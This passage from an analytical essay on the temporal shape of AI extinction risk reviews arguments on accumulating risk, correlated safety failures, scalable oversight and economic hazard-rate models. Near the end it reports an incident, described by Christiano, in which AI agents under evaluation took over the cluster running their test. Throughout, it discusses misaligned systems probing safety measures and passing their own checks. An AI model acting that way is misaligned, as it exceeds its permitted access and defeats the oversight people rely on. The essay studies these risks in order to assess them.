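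Decisive and accumulative risks differ in how a catastrophe happens, which is separate from how often the danger comes. Vredenburgh's example of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist. An accumulative risk could arise just once if society learned to repair the damage.

Accumulative risk makes it harder to tell when the danger is over. Vredenburgh argues that even if AI stopped improving, people could keep weakening banks, armies and governments by adding existing systems to them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to threaten humanity, so the halt in progress wouldn't count as a technical plateau. That keeps their definition consistent, but it means nobody could be sure AI had reached a plateau until centuries later. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has a related gap,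 because she leaves open how much damage society could absorb before it reached the critical point.

### The argument that small risks add up

Cappelen and colleagues think that people could oversee dangerous AI successfully for a while but would probably fail in the end. Their argument has four parts:

1. Every safety measure depends on something fallible. A human supervisor can miss an attack, and a shutdown switch can fail.
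2. The measures have to work for thousands of years, on many systems in different places. Unless the risks are perfectly correlated, even small ones add up.
3. AI can help people make AI safer, but danger and safety won't always grow at the same speed. New abilities will sometimes appear before anyone can control them.
4. Developers won't stop at a safe level. While their systems are safe they will keep making them more powerful, and they may give up a little control in exchange for a lot more power.

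The required standard is high. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the average risk can't exceed about 1 in 28,000 a year. But the first part of the argument doesn't show that this is unattainable. A measure can be fallible and still fail extremely rarely, as redundant computers do. The better reason for pessimism is that a misaligned AI system, unlike a broken component, might look for weaknesses in the other components.

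Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk depends on what is correlated. Disaster is more likely when safety measures such as alignment and oversight fail together, but long survival is more likely when the outcomes of successive tests are correlated. A training method shared by all AI systems could have both effects, because a bad method would make every system fail at once, while a good one would keep later generations safe too.

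Perfect correlation over time would turn a recurring danger into a single one, but partial correlation only delays the problem. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a fatal flaw common to all generations, which the first test would expose, and a separate 1% risk that arises afresh every decade. The total for the first decade is again about 10%. The chance of surviving a millennium is

0.91 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.33

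or 33%, compared with 0.003% if the whole 10% arose afresh each time. Over 3,000 years, it falls to 4.5%. So Cappelen and colleagues are right that the correlation has to be almost perfect, provided that the fresh part of the risk never shrinks. The example also assumes that the first test exposes the common flaw. A flaw that is harmless in weak systems could survive many tests and cause a disaster only in a much stronger one.

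The third part has the same weakness as the first. Suppose danger gets ahead of safety once every fifty years, with a 5% risk of extinction each time and none in between. Over 3,000 years there would be 60 such episodes, and humanity would have a 4.6% chance of surviving them all. If the risk halved from each episode to the next, the chance of survival would be 90%. Dangerous periods can therefore keep returning without making extinction likely, as long as the risk falls fast enough from one to the next that the sum of the risks stays small.

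For the fourth part, Cappelen and colleagues point out that many AI systems had practically no chance of causing serious harm, yet developers kept building more powerful ones. This is good evidence about how companies behave in a race, but weak evidence about the next few thousand years. AI might reach physical limits, or a single institution might gain permanent control of its development. Either would end the succession of more powerful systems, though people would still have to live with the ones already built.

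### Whether AI can make later AI safer

The most direct way to make the risk fall is to use each generation of AI to check the next. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a possible route to survival. If each check had an independent 1% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance of no such mistake over fifty generations would be 61%. If the chance of a mistake started at 1% and halved with each generation, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be 98%. But one mistake could lead to others, because a misaligned system that passed its check would then check its successor.

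Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of success from the track record of existing techniques. Over a long period, whether the error rate is falling matters more than its current level. The track record can show whether it is falling, but not whether the trend will continue once AI systems are much more capable than the people judging the results.

AI could also lower other risks. Growiec and Prettner mention vaccines, nuclear disarmament and settlements on other planets, but add that AI might instead help people design deadly pathogens or make nuclear war more likely. Suppose other dangers cause a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. Humanity's expected future would then be 1,000 years. If AI brought an immediate, one-time 10% risk and then cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the expected future would grow to 9,000 years. If AI brought a 10% risk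 every decade, the expected future would be less than a century, even if AI removed every other danger.

Growiec and Prettner think AI without guaranteed alignment would probably reduce humanity's expected lifespan to decades. That is their judgement and doesn't follow from their equations. The estimate would be true only if the first risk were very large or the danger kept returning.

### Hazard rates in economic models

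Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a government acting in everyone's interest should accept in return for faster economic growth. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one run by AI, where it might grow by 30%. For a danger that builds up as the economy grows, they use two formulas for the hazard rate m:

m = ε × log C

m = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

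C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. In the first formula, ε determines how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount every year without limit, as in the last row of the opening table. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is √(π/(2εg)). With ε = 0.001, this is 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%.

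In the second formula, the hazard levels off at m̄, and ζ determines how quickly. Extinction is still certain eventually, but growth can't push the risk above m̄. If m̄ is 0.01% a year, the expected lifespan is at least 10,000 years however rich people become.

The table shows the highest risk that the government in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept if AI raised growth to 30% and the government discounted the future by 3% a year. The parameter θ measures risk aversion. At θ = 1, extra consumption can raise wellbeing without limit, while at θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, wellbeing has an upper limit.

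| Form of the risk | θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | At least 196 years away | At least 42 years away |
| One immediate risk | 0.28% | 45% |
| Hazard that levels off | Ceiling of 0.009% a year | Ceiling of 1.65% a year |
| Hazard that rises without limit | Practically none | ε of about 0.0009 |

(One passage in the paper gives the limit for an immediate risk as 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the summary both give 0.28%.)

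The results depend heavily on both whether the danger recurs and the assumptions about wellbeing. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the survival minimum. At θ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so faster growth could add almost nothing. If consumption were only 50 times the minimum, the same formula would put the acceptable one-time risk at 8.8%.

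Discounting has a large effect too. A hazard of 1.65% a year, which the government would accept at θ = 1, leaves humanity a 19% chance of surviving a century. The government accepts it because, at a 3% discount rate, wellbeing a century from now counts only a twentieth as much as wellbeing today. At a discount rate of 0.2% and θ = 1.5, certain extinction would have to be at least 3,567 years away for the government to accept it.

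Growiec and Prettner conclude that nobody should build AI that creates a hazard of the first kind, at least at θ = 1.5. Their conclusion applies to AI whose goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger, so nothing is spent on safety as the hazard rises. If the AI's goals could still be corrected, they would expect it to respond as society does in Aschenbrenner's model, by moving resources into safety until the risk fell.

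### Evidence for one shape over another

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether the danger is temporary. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely: AI poses a 10% risk in the first decade and no risk afterward, or it poses a 10% risk in every decade. If humanity survives the first decade, they should still find the hypotheses equally likely, because survival had a 90% chance under both. After a century without catastrophe, their credence that the risk was limited to the first decade should have risen to only 72%.

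Survival so far is even weaker evidence of safety while AI systems keep getting stronger. Hubinger considers current models low-risk and sees the main danger in recursive self-improvement. If so, we should expect uneventful years before that point whether the later danger is great or small. If the hazard doubled every decade from an unknown starting level, the estimated risk would settle at about 7% a year no matter how long humanity had survived. The good years in the banking example also gave no warning, because reserves were falling before the system failed.

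If a safety method worked unchanged on several generations of much stronger systems, that would suggest the danger fades after the first transition. A levelling off in AI abilities would also suggest this. If each generation defeated methods that had worked on the one before, a recurring danger would look more likely, especially if the failures did not become less serious.

Near misses can provide evidence about whether the danger keeps returning, without a catastrophe. Christiano describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a real takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. A single incident like this raises the estimate of the danger but doesn't show whether the danger will return. To judge that, researchers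 would need to know whether similar failures became rarer as developers corrected them, and whether the corrections still worked on stronger systems.

A slow build-up would need different measurements, because there might be no near misses until late. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring society's resilience, much as central banks have used stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis to see how banks would cope with sudden losses. A comparable test for AI might measure how long hospitals or power grids could keep running if their AI systems failed. If that time shortened year after year, that would be evidence of growing danger, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.
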